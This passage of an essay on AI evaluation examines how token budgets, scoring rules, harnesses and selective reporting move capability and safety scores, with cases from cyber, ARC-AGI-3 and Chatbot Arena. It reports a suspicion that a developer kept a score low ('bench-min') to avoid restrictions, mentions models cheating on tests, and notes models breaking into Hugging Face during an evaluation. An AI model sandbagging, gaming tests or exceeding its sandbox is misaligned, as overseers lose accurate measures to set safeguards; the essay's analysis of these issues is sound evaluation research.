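Even if every success on a scaling curve is genuine, the tester still has to choose the largest token budget to test. That choice matters most when someone will act on whether the score is above or below a fixed threshold.

### When the budget decides the verdict

Suppose a model scores 20% with 1 million tokens per task, counting input, output and reasoning, and gains 10 points each time the budget doubles. It would score 30% at 2 million, 40% at 4 million and 50% at 8 million. If a rule requires safeguards at 50%, a tester who stops at 4 million tokens would clear the model but one who stops at 8 million would not, even though neither made a mistake. If the model gained only 1 point per doubling, it would score 23% at 8 million, and both testers would clear it.

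As long as the gain per doubling, g, stays constant, a model that scores S₀ with a budget of B₀ reaches the threshold T at a budget of

B = B₀ × 2^((T − S₀) / g)

The table applies this to a model that starts at 20% with 1 million tokens. The costs use AISI's estimate of $85 for 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.5.

| Gain per doubling | Score at 50 million tokens | Budget needed to reach 50% | Cost of one attempt at that budget |
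|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 76% | 8 million | $7 |
| 5 points | 48% | 64 million | $54 |
| 2 points | 31% | 33 billion | $28,000 |
| 1 point | 26% | 1 quadrillion | $900 million |

When a model's score barely rises with more tokens, the budget hardly affects whether it crosses a threshold unless the score is already close. A model that scores 49% could cross a 50% threshold through ordinary variation between runs, so the tester would learn more from extra runs than from extra tokens.

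Most measured curves are less steep than the one in the first row. Above the usual budgets, the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested gained about 3.5 points per doubling on FrontierMath and almost nothing on HealthBench. At the FrontierMath rate, a 30-point rise would take about 370 times the budget. Cybersecurity curves can be steeper. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would cross a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens.

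The scoring rule can also move a result across a threshold without any extra tokens. In one of its biology tests, OpenAI compares models with an expert baseline of 80%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when refusals counted as failures and 83.8% when they counted as successes. OpenAI reports both scores because a model that refuses may still have the knowledge.

### All-or-nothing scoring

A pass-or-fail rule can make gradual improvement look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in response to reports that some abilities appeared abruptly once models were large enough. Their paper dealt with model size, not token budgets. They gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3 models of increasing size. The scores jumped when only a completely correct answer counted, but the same models improved smoothly when the researchers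 measured how far each answer was from the correct one. They also found that more than 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

The same arithmetic applies to a longer job. If a job has 30 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job 21% of the time. If a larger budget lets it check its work and raises its accuracy per step to 98%, it completes the job 55% of the time. A 3-point rise in accuracy per step therefore raises the pass rate by 33 points, which takes it past a 50% threshold.

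Perhaps a safety rule should still depend on the pass rate rather than partial credit, since an attack that fails at the last step doesn't take over the network. But partial scores can warn a tester that a jump is close. OpenAI uses similar reasoning in biology. Because errors compound over the many steps of a project, it sets a threshold for a single step, the prediction of which proteins will bind.

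Comparisons with people can also depend on a threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes research tasks that an agent can pass by beating the score a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. METR points out that keeping the agent's full score and estimating how long a person would need to match it is much more statistically efficient than recording only a pass or fail. An agent that just misses the 40-hour score would then get credit for perhaps 38 hours of work instead of none.

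### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI measured how the token budget affects a model's time horizon at 80% success. On its capture-the-flag tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the strongest models from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. A low cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and a strong model's horizon depends mainly on those tasks.

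For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend in the horizon was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, and a trend 60% steeper would double it every 2.9 months. Models would then reach 40-hour tasks in about 20 months on the low-budget figures, starting from a 2-hour horizon, but in less than 5 months on the high-budget figures, starting from a 14-hour horizon. This comparison is rough because AISI fitted the 4.7-month trend to a longer period.

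The 14-hour estimate is uncertain, partly because it is longer than any task AISI tested. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. For most of the suite, AISI also relies on experts' guesses of how long a task takes instead of timing people.

The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizons. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the modelling assumptions behind its own time horizons for software tasks raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If AISI's estimates are about as sensitive, the choice of curve affects them less than the token budget, which multiplied the frontier horizon by seven.

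If AISI got the low-budget scores by cutting longer runs short, the true gap could also be smaller, because agents that knew their budget might have worked faster.

### Why evaluators keep low caps

AISI kept the 2.5-million-token cap, though it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. AISI explains that without the cap, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their time horizons. If a model solves nearly everything, its success rate never falls to 80% within the test. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt without it. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even with the cap.

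AISI's later estimates at 50 million tokens use a penalised fit, which can give a finite estimate even when a model hardly ever fails. The estimate then depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which is another reason to treat the 14-hour figure as approximate.

Saturation can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were hard to tell apart on the benchmarks first used to compare them because both scored close to the maximum. The harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed a large gap. A token cap can separate two such models on the old tasks, but the scores then partly reflect how many tokens each model needs. A model that needs 3 million tokens for a task fails under AISI's cap even if it would succeed every time with 4 million.

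The cap does keep results comparable over time. AISI gave each model the same 2.5 million tokens, so a rise in the horizon reflects a change in the models. McFadyen and colleagues also want matched budgets when evaluators compare generations of models for policy purposes, but across a wide range of budgets rather than at a single low one. A tester could report the old capped score to show the trend and a high-budget score on harder tasks to show the level of ability.

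Large token budgets take money and time that outside testers often lack. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that compute costs are rising sharply and that some testers say they are getting far less time with models before release. Long tests of a capable attacker also carry risk, as OpenAI found when its models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### Which budget should a safety test use?

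Before releasing a new model, developers usually test whether it could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, and they may delay the release if it crosses a capability threshold. In *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, mtslive quotes Noam Brown's question about this practice: if capability depends on how much compute a model uses, "at what inference budget should safety evaluations be run?"

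A developer could set the token limit at what a typical customer spends. This would show what most users can do, but a safety test is meant to guard against attackers, who can spend far more on a single valuable target.

The developer could instead match the attacker's budget, which depends on who the attacker is. Even AISI's 100-million-token runs cost only about $85 each, far below the $10 million a state could spend in a hypothetical from the Stanford CS224R slides. Running AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times each at $10 million per attempt would cost about $3.6 billion. A developer can afford to spend $10 million per attempt on a few targets at most.

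McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at both high and low token budgets matter. High-budget results show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and low-budget results show what everyone else could. A safety rule could therefore use several thresholds. A model that can complete an attack for $50 might call for stricter safeguards than one that needs $1 million, because many more people could afford the attack.

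One reasonable objection to testing at the highest budgets is that an attacker with $10 million could hire people instead. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for the NanoGPT speedrun, that would buy more than 30 years of expert work, which might well produce the same attack. A model's success at that budget adds to the danger only if the model is better, faster or easier to keep secret than the human team. METR's comparison of an agent with a person given the same money is therefore useful for safety tests too.

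But when one model succeeds at great expense, later models may succeed for less. Ruiloba Portilla reports that the cost of running the evaluations in one general index of AI performance has been falling about 73-fold a year. At that rate, a $10 million attack would cost about $137,000 after a year and $1,900 after two. Cyberattacks may not get cheaper that quickly, but even a much slower fall in cost would let many more attackers afford them.

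Brown proposes that developers update their safety frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use". The proposal doesn't define "realistic", and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose a low compute figure. In June 2026, OpenAI faced suspicion that it had done so.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the score just below Mythos

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress towards an attack. OpenAI listed Sol at 73.5% on this benchmark, just below Claude Mythos Preview's 74.2%. Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored 78%, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*.

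Some commentators suspected that OpenAI had stopped the test early to keep Sol's score below Mythos 5's, a tactic one of them called "bench-min". mtslive's case rests on OpenAI's chart of score against output tokens, where GPT-5.5's curve begins to flatten soon after 100,000 tokens but Sol's is still climbing where it ends. The newsletter's author thinks Sol would have matched or passed Mythos 5 with a larger budget, but doesn't know whether the suspicion is true and says there may well be other reasons for the result.

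Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the chart similarly. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, he describes Sol as improving rapidly past 70% with no clear sign of stopping there.

OpenAI had a possible motive, since the US government had just restricted Anthropic's strongest models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg reported that a US official had confirmed the department's letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

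The newsletter is also right that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government, of which there were about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, after testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. A White House official disputed that the government had cleared the model, and told Axios that companies need no such permission and that the testing was voluntary (*Scoop*, 2026).

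These reports weaken the suspicion in two ways. First, Anthropic said that officials had acted on Fable 5 because they had learned of a way around its safeguards. The officials did not cite a benchmark score, so a lower score on ExploitBench would not have addressed their concern. Second, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month before the launch, and two White House offices had asked for a limited release before OpenAI published the chart, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The officials had much better information than a chart, and they restricted the model anyway. The newsletter argues that a more boastful launch might have led to a harsher response, which is possible but can't be checked.

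OpenAI doesn't seem to have tried to hide Sol's ability in its own publications. It published the whole curve, which was visibly still rising. It also advertised that Sol was "competitive with Mythos Preview" while using about a third of the output tokens, which it would hardly have done if it wanted the model to seem harmless. The Decoder puts the point where Sol matches Mythos Preview at around 150,000 output tokens.

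The curve's endpoint may also have an ordinary explanation. OpenAI ran the benchmark's own harness, and if it kept the standard limit of 300 turns, as Anthropic did for its models, the benchmark's designers decided how long Sol could work. Each point on the curve is a different reasoning setting, so the last may be the highest that OpenAI tried. Sol has a stronger mode, Ultra, which divides work among several agents and raised its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 88.8% to 91.9%. Running ExploitBench in Ultra mode, or with more than 300 turns, would show how much higher Sol can score, but it wouldn't reveal OpenAI's motive.

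OpenAI's safety rating for Sol did not depend on its ExploitBench score. OpenAI lists the benchmark as informational, with no threshold attached, so Sol could have outscored Mythos 5 without triggering any rule. OpenAI had already rated Sol High for cybersecurity, the second-highest level in its framework. The open question was whether Sol was Critical. A model is Critical if it can develop working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

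For that decision, OpenAI used a separate test called VulnLMP, in which Sol spent days at a time looking for unknown flaws in widely used software. Sol found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, including one case where GPT-5.5 had caused only a crash. It never produced a complete attack. OpenAI says the main obstacle was judging which leads to pursue and how to develop them, not the breadth of the search. If so, running more copies of Sol might not have helped much.

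Outside testers broadly agreed that Sol was not a large improvement over GPT-5.5. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of attacks on current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. With counts this small, the difference could be due to chance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws, and that Sol cost about the same per success or slightly more. AISI saw a clearer improvement on The Last Ones.

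Mowshowitz also places Sol below Mythos 5, perhaps a third of the way up from GPT-5.5, because he thinks Mythos is much better at completing attacks. He expects Mythos would count as Critical under OpenAI's definition. His doubts are therefore mainly about where OpenAI would draw the line, and he accepts that Sol's failure to complete an attack puts it below that line.

This evidence makes a deliberate stop on ExploitBench unlikely, though it doesn't rule one out. The missing data on VulnLMP is a more serious problem, because those runs informed the decision about the Critical level and ExploitBench did not. OpenAI says the runs used high test-time compute, but it gives no figure in tokens or dollars and no curve. Readers therefore can't tell whether Sol was still improving on VulnLMP, as it was on ExploitBench.

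### What frameworks and laws say about budgets

OpenAI defines its High and Critical thresholds by what a model can do, without specifying a budget. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework comes closest to a budget rule by calling for tests that use the most capable settings and the best available harnesses to approximate the full capability that the expected adversary could extract. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since revised, called for enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. Both tie the budget to an attacker, as Brown's question suggests they should, but neither specifies how much money that attacker has.

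Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to elicit as much from their models in testing as relevant attackers could, and to give their testers enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The code sets no minimum in tokens or dollars, so two developers could follow it with very different budgets.

Laws more often set thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires the largest developers to publish how they assess dangerous capabilities. These thresholds determine which developers have duties, and they are easier to check than capabilities. But a model just below a threshold may perform like a larger one if it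 can use more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that about 25 times as much test-time compute can make up for a tenfold reduction in training compute. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below California's threshold, yet with 25 times the test-time compute it might match one trained with 3 × 10²⁶. This estimate is an average, and larger models gained more from each token on long, difficult tasks, so the substitution would probably work less well for the most dangerous tasks.

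The US executive order of 2 June 2026 required the administration to set up a classified process by August for assessing AI models' cyber capabilities and deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models", Axios reported. Because the process is classified, outsiders may never learn what token budget the government uses, even though that budget could determine whether a model is covered.

### Projecting high-budget results from cheaper runs

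Testers who can't match an attacker's budget could estimate the result from tests with smaller budgets. Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* recommends this, arguing that a model may seem safe in a limited test and become unsafe when attackers apply more compute, for example by generating many variants of a prompt or using other models to improve an attack. The Stanford slides also recommend it. AISI suggests extrapolating from the curves that testers already measure, and is developing methods to do so.

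Some evidence suggests that extrapolating from smaller token budgets could work over short distances. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points up to 50 million tokens. A straight line through the results below 10 million tokens, drawn on a logarithmic axis, should therefore have come fairly close to the average score at 50 million. But that is only a fivefold increase, while a $10 million attack has 100,000 times the budget of a $100 test.

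Errors grow quickly when scores are extrapolated further beyond the tested token budgets. Suppose separate runs give a model 10% at 1 million tokens and 20% at 10 million, each with a margin of ±4 points. A straight line on a log scale of tokens predicts 40% at 1 billion, but the margin has grown to about ±14 points. Even if the trend is straight, the true score could be from 26% to 54%, a range that includes a 50% threshold. The trend must also flatten eventually, since the line would exceed 100% beyond 1 quadrillion tokens.

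No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who counted only complete attacks and stopped at 20 million tokens would have recorded a pass rate of zero. They might then have projected zero at 100 million, where the newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. Counting completed steps would have shown progress well before then. The mirage argument is useful in practice here, because partial scores give a tester something to extrapolate when the pass rate is still zero.

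Partial scores can also overestimate how often a model will complete a whole task. Suppose a model completes each of the first three stages of a four-stage attack in half of its attempts. A tester who assumes the same rate for the last stage might expect the model to complete all four about 6% of the time. But if the last stage takes a skill that the model lacks, the true rate is zero at any budget. OpenAI's account of VulnLMP describes roughly this situation, in which a model made many promising starts but completed no attack. Extrapolating from partial scores can't show whether a larger budget would supply the missing judgement.

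A projection also cannot predict how an agent will behave in a run much longer than any that testers have seen. The Stanford CS224R slides describe a hypothetical model that works for months and state that the only way to learn what it would do after the first month is to run it.

AISI is also working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. It checks whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget rises. If it has, the tester has some reason to stop raising it. This is safer than a long extrapolation, but a harness can produce a plateau by ending runs early, as the SWE-Bench Pro curve shows.

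Testers could combine these methods by using cheap runs to decide where to spend more. If the top of the projected range at an attacker's budget is well below the threshold, a developer can reasonably proceed. If the range includes the threshold, the developer can pay for a few full-length runs on the most relevant tasks or apply the safeguards without waiting for a precise score. Someone still has to fix the attacker's budget before the results are known, because a developer who sets it afterwards could pick one that produces the result they want.

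## Goodhart's law when many scores are pursued

A developer who chooses the token budget after seeing the results is also choosing the score. Developers have the same freedom with harnesses, prompts, reasoning settings and the list of benchmarks they publish, and each choice can raise a headline score without improving the model. Goodhart's law describes the general problem. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

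### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law. In each, someone uses a measure, M, in place of a goal, G. For an agent benchmark, G is how well the agent would do the intended work for a user, and M is the agent's score.

Regressional Goodhart needs only random error. If M = G + noise, a high score reflects both ability and luck, so selecting the highest score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. A developer who runs a model at five token budgets and publishes the best result may have picked the budget with the luckiest runs. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

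Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes M beyond the range in which its relationship with G held. Suppose a programming benchmark's tests usually classify an agent's first program correctly. If a larger token budget lets the agent submit hundreds of programs, the tests can become unreliable, because most of the later programs that pass may be incorrect.

In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Strong agents can often make use of long runs, so long runs may be a sign of ability. But a harness that prompts a weak agent to keep going makes its runs longer without making it stronger. ExploitBench added prompts of this kind, which helped GPT-5.5 but hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro.

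Adversarial Goodhart involves people or other agents whose aims differ from those of whoever chose the measure. In the traditional story, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A leaderboard that tests every model at 2.5 million tokens gives developers a reason to tune their models for that budget, even if the models get worse at longer work. Models that cheat on tests are another example. So would be a developer that kept a score low to avoid restrictions, as mtslive suspected OpenAI of doing.

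Pursuing a measure too hard can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure M and the goal G differ by a very large amount. Harm is more likely when the gap between them is long-tailed, meaning that huge differences are rare but not negligible. In SpecBench, one huge gap caused harm when a fake compiler with a high visible score displaced a genuine one.

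### The best of ten equal set-ups

The size of the regressional effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer tries n set-ups that are all equally good, and each score has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. The expected best score is

true score + σ × e(n)

Here e(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. With an error of 3 points, the best score is too high by these amounts on average:

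| Set-ups tried | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points |

An error of 3 points is realistic, since a benchmark with about 270 independent pass-or-fail runs has an error that size when the success rate is 60%. Five token budgets in two harnesses already make ten set-ups, and trying ten prompts with each would make 100.

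Selecting the best of several scores can also make a scaling curve steeper. If a developer tries ten set-ups at 50 million tokens but only one at 1 million, the curve will rise by 4.6 points on average even if the extra tokens do nothing. That is about half the rise that McFadyen and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench for a tenfold increase in the budget. The effect is smaller when a tester takes the scores for several budgets from the same long runs, because much of the random variation is common to those scores.

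The remedy is to run the winning set-up again and report only the new result. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over, so the second score is right on average. A tester who can't rerun it can shrink the first score towards the mean. *Embedded Agency* refers to this kind of Bayesian correction when it describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat. If the true quality of the set-ups also varies, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten will score about 6.5 points above the average, and half of that lead will be luck.

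### Many benchmarks and a choice of headlines

A new model usually comes with scores on many benchmarks, each with its own harness, budget and scoring rule. Averaging them reduces random error and protects against some kinds of gaming. If ten scores have independent errors of 3 points, their average has an error of about 0.9 points. A grader fault that adds 20 points to one score adds 2 to the average, so a developer would have to exploit faults in most of the benchmarks to gain much.

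This protection fails if the developer selects a separate set-up for each benchmark. Picking the best of ten equally good set-ups for each benchmark raises every score, and therefore the average, by an expected 4.6 points. If the developer has to use one set-up for all ten benchmarks and picks the one with the best average, the expected gain is only 1.5 points. Requiring the same harness and token budget across benchmarks therefore removes most of the gain from selection, although one budget may suit some tasks badly.

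Averaging also does less when benchmarks share flaws. If n scores each have error σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average is

σ × √(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n))

With σ at 3 points and ρ at 0.5, averaging ten benchmarks leaves an error of 2.2 points, and adding more benchmarks would never bring it below 2.1. Errors might be correlated because one model grades several of the benchmarks and gives higher scores to a certain style of answer, or because one harness loses track of long runs on all of them.

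A shared training target is worse, because it can raise every score at once. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine students who take two tests with correlated results. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, both scores may rise, but they become less correlated with each other and with what the students know. Someone who averaged the two scores would see the rise but not the weaker correlations.

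Developers also choose which results to feature. If two models are equally good and each score has an error of 3 points, a developer that shows only the three of ten benchmarks that most favour its own model will show it leading by an average of about 4.5 points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the graphs in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 as somewhat selected, though readers could click through to the others. One graph shows a rival, Claude Fable 5.2, at its most expensive setting. The setting matters because Fable 5.2 leads an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis at that setting but only ties with its rivals at a lower one.

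### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

When a tester changes a set-up and the score rises, the change may have brought out more of what the model can already do, which is called elicitation, or it may have fitted the set-up to the test. Only elicitation should also help on similar tasks that played no part in choosing the set-up.

Chatbot Arena is an unusually well-documented case. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

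To measure the benefit, they submitted the same version of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice, without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If these margins are 95% intervals, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. The best of 27 identical copies would gain just over 20 points by chance.

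Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so its best one may have gained more. In a second experiment, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so some of it is probably real. How much a developer could gain in total is unclear, because the paper's summary reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while its main text reports about 50 points from 20 versions.

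Choosing the better of two real candidates is a normal part of development, and users benefit if they receive the winner. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one customers could use. They recommend that the site permanently publish every private result and limit developers to perhaps three versions at a time. Publishing every result would show readers how many versions a developer had tried, so they could correct for selection.

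Private tests also give developers more Arena prompts to train on. When the team raised the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% while keeping the amount of training fixed, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test whose results closely track Arena ratings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This looks like fitting to the test, and would be a real improvement only for a developer whose customers want roughly what Arena's voters want.

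### Practice at the kind of question

Developers can also fit a model to a test without seeing its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the effects of training on material that resembles the test, such as question-and-answer exercises. They don't consider this cheating, and think it may be unavoidable.

One study compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At the same amount of training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After every model received the same extra training on similar questions, the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Models with more training compute still did better, so the lead didn't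 shrink because scores had hit a ceiling.

Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models led because they had practised more. Giving only the older models the extra training reproduced a lead of similar size, about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The team also took two benchmarks on which newer models had no lead and rewrote them as MMLU-style multiple-choice questions. The newer models then pulled ahead because they had become better at multiple-choice questions. They had probably not memorised the answers, since they would then have led in the original format too.

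Practice also raised scores on five other benchmarks, so an average of all seven would still have overstated the progress. To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model equal practice. Outsiders can do this with open models but usually not with the strongest commercial ones. The models they tested had at most 70 billion parameters and answered short questions, so the size of the effect on today's agents is unknown.

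### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is about harnesses, not training. ARC Prize launched this version of its puzzle test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games on a coloured grid, in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the agent took, then squaring the result. If the player needed 10 actions and the agent took 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so an agent can use many tokens thinking about each move without losing points, but it can't do well by trying everything.

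ARC Prize expected people to fit harnesses to the games. To demonstrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize therefore decided to use the same minimal interface for every model on its official leaderboard.

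OpenAI thought this interface was limiting its models' performance. It discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes keeping the reasoning and replacing the dropped messages with summaries (compaction). With both changes, Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

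This is mostly good evidence of elicitation. The two settings contain no advice about the games, and OpenAI already used them in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so ordinary users had the same help. The drop in token use also makes sense if the model no longer had to solve the same problem repeatedly. But OpenAI reported results only for its own model and only on public games, and it had a strong incentive to publish a change that helped. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

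This result also means that each harness needs its own curve of score against tokens. Under the official harness, Sol used about six times as many tokens as under the other and scored about a third as much, so a chart that mixed the two would make it look as if using more tokens lowered the score.

### 100% in one harness and 70% in another

ARC Prize soon ran a stronger test itself. In September 2026 it tried GPT-6 Astra in both kinds of harness on 55 games that it keeps largely private. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores at each level of reasoning effort, with costs to the nearest $1,000:

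| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The benefit held up on games that OpenAI hadn't used to choose the settings, which is strong evidence that the harness wasn't fitted to the public games. Picking the best of the six reasoning levels can't explain the benefit either, because the best Adapter score is only 1.6 points above the average of the six, and the worst is 34 points above the best Standard score. The more expensive runs also tended to score lower, probably because an agent that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns. A curve of score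 against dollars would therefore slope downwards, even though more reasoning effort generally helped in the Standard harness.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, features the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. Both scores are real. ARC Prize explains that the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Someone choosing a product would usually want the Adapter score, provided that rival models are also tested with their own features.

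Comparing scores across harnesses can mislead readers. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, with no harness labels, which suggests a rise of 92 points in two months. In the Standard harness, the score rose 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the change of harness accounts for the other 37. ARC Prize also applies its spending limit inconsistently. Its testing policy caps a run at $10,000, which kept o3's 87.5% off an earlier leaderboard, but all 12 of Astra's runs cost at least $17,000.

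In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted set-up and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. The adapted set-up can no longer measure any improvement from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. The standard one shows a gain of nearly 8 points, though part of that could be luck because ARC Prize uses single runs instead of averages. The standard set-up, with its weaker harness, is still useful for ranking models, even if it understates what they can do.

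None of these comparisons shows why GPT-6 did so much better than GPT-5.6 in the same harness. It may be better at unfamiliar games in general, or OpenAI may have trained it on many games like these. ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI material in training, but not that it was deliberately trained on the puzzles, since they are all over the internet.

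ARC Prize looks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and private games, but it describes the public games as easier in its April paper and harder in its testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, which is consistent with the public games being easier. Until ARC Prize settles which set is harder, it is difficult to tell whether the gap reflects overfitting.

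The equal-practice method would be more informative here. OpenAI could train GPT-5.6 on many similar games and retest it in the Standard harness. If it caught up with GPT-6, most of the 55-point gain would probably have come from practice. If it stayed far behind, that would suggest GPT-6 had a broader ability. As a second check, an outside tester could run both models on new games in an unfamiliar format without needing access to either model's training.

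## Whether high-budget scores hold outside the benchmark

New games in an unfamiliar format would still be a benchmark with known answers. The strongest test of whether extra tokens give an agent real ability is a problem nobody has solved. If an agent proves something for the first time, it can't have memorised the proof or found it in a hidden file, and its developer can't have fitted a harness to the answer. Such results are rare, though, and developers announce successes more often than they count failures.

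### A conjecture that turned out to be false

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. The best construction anyone knew, based on a rescaled grid, gives

n^(1 + C / log log n)

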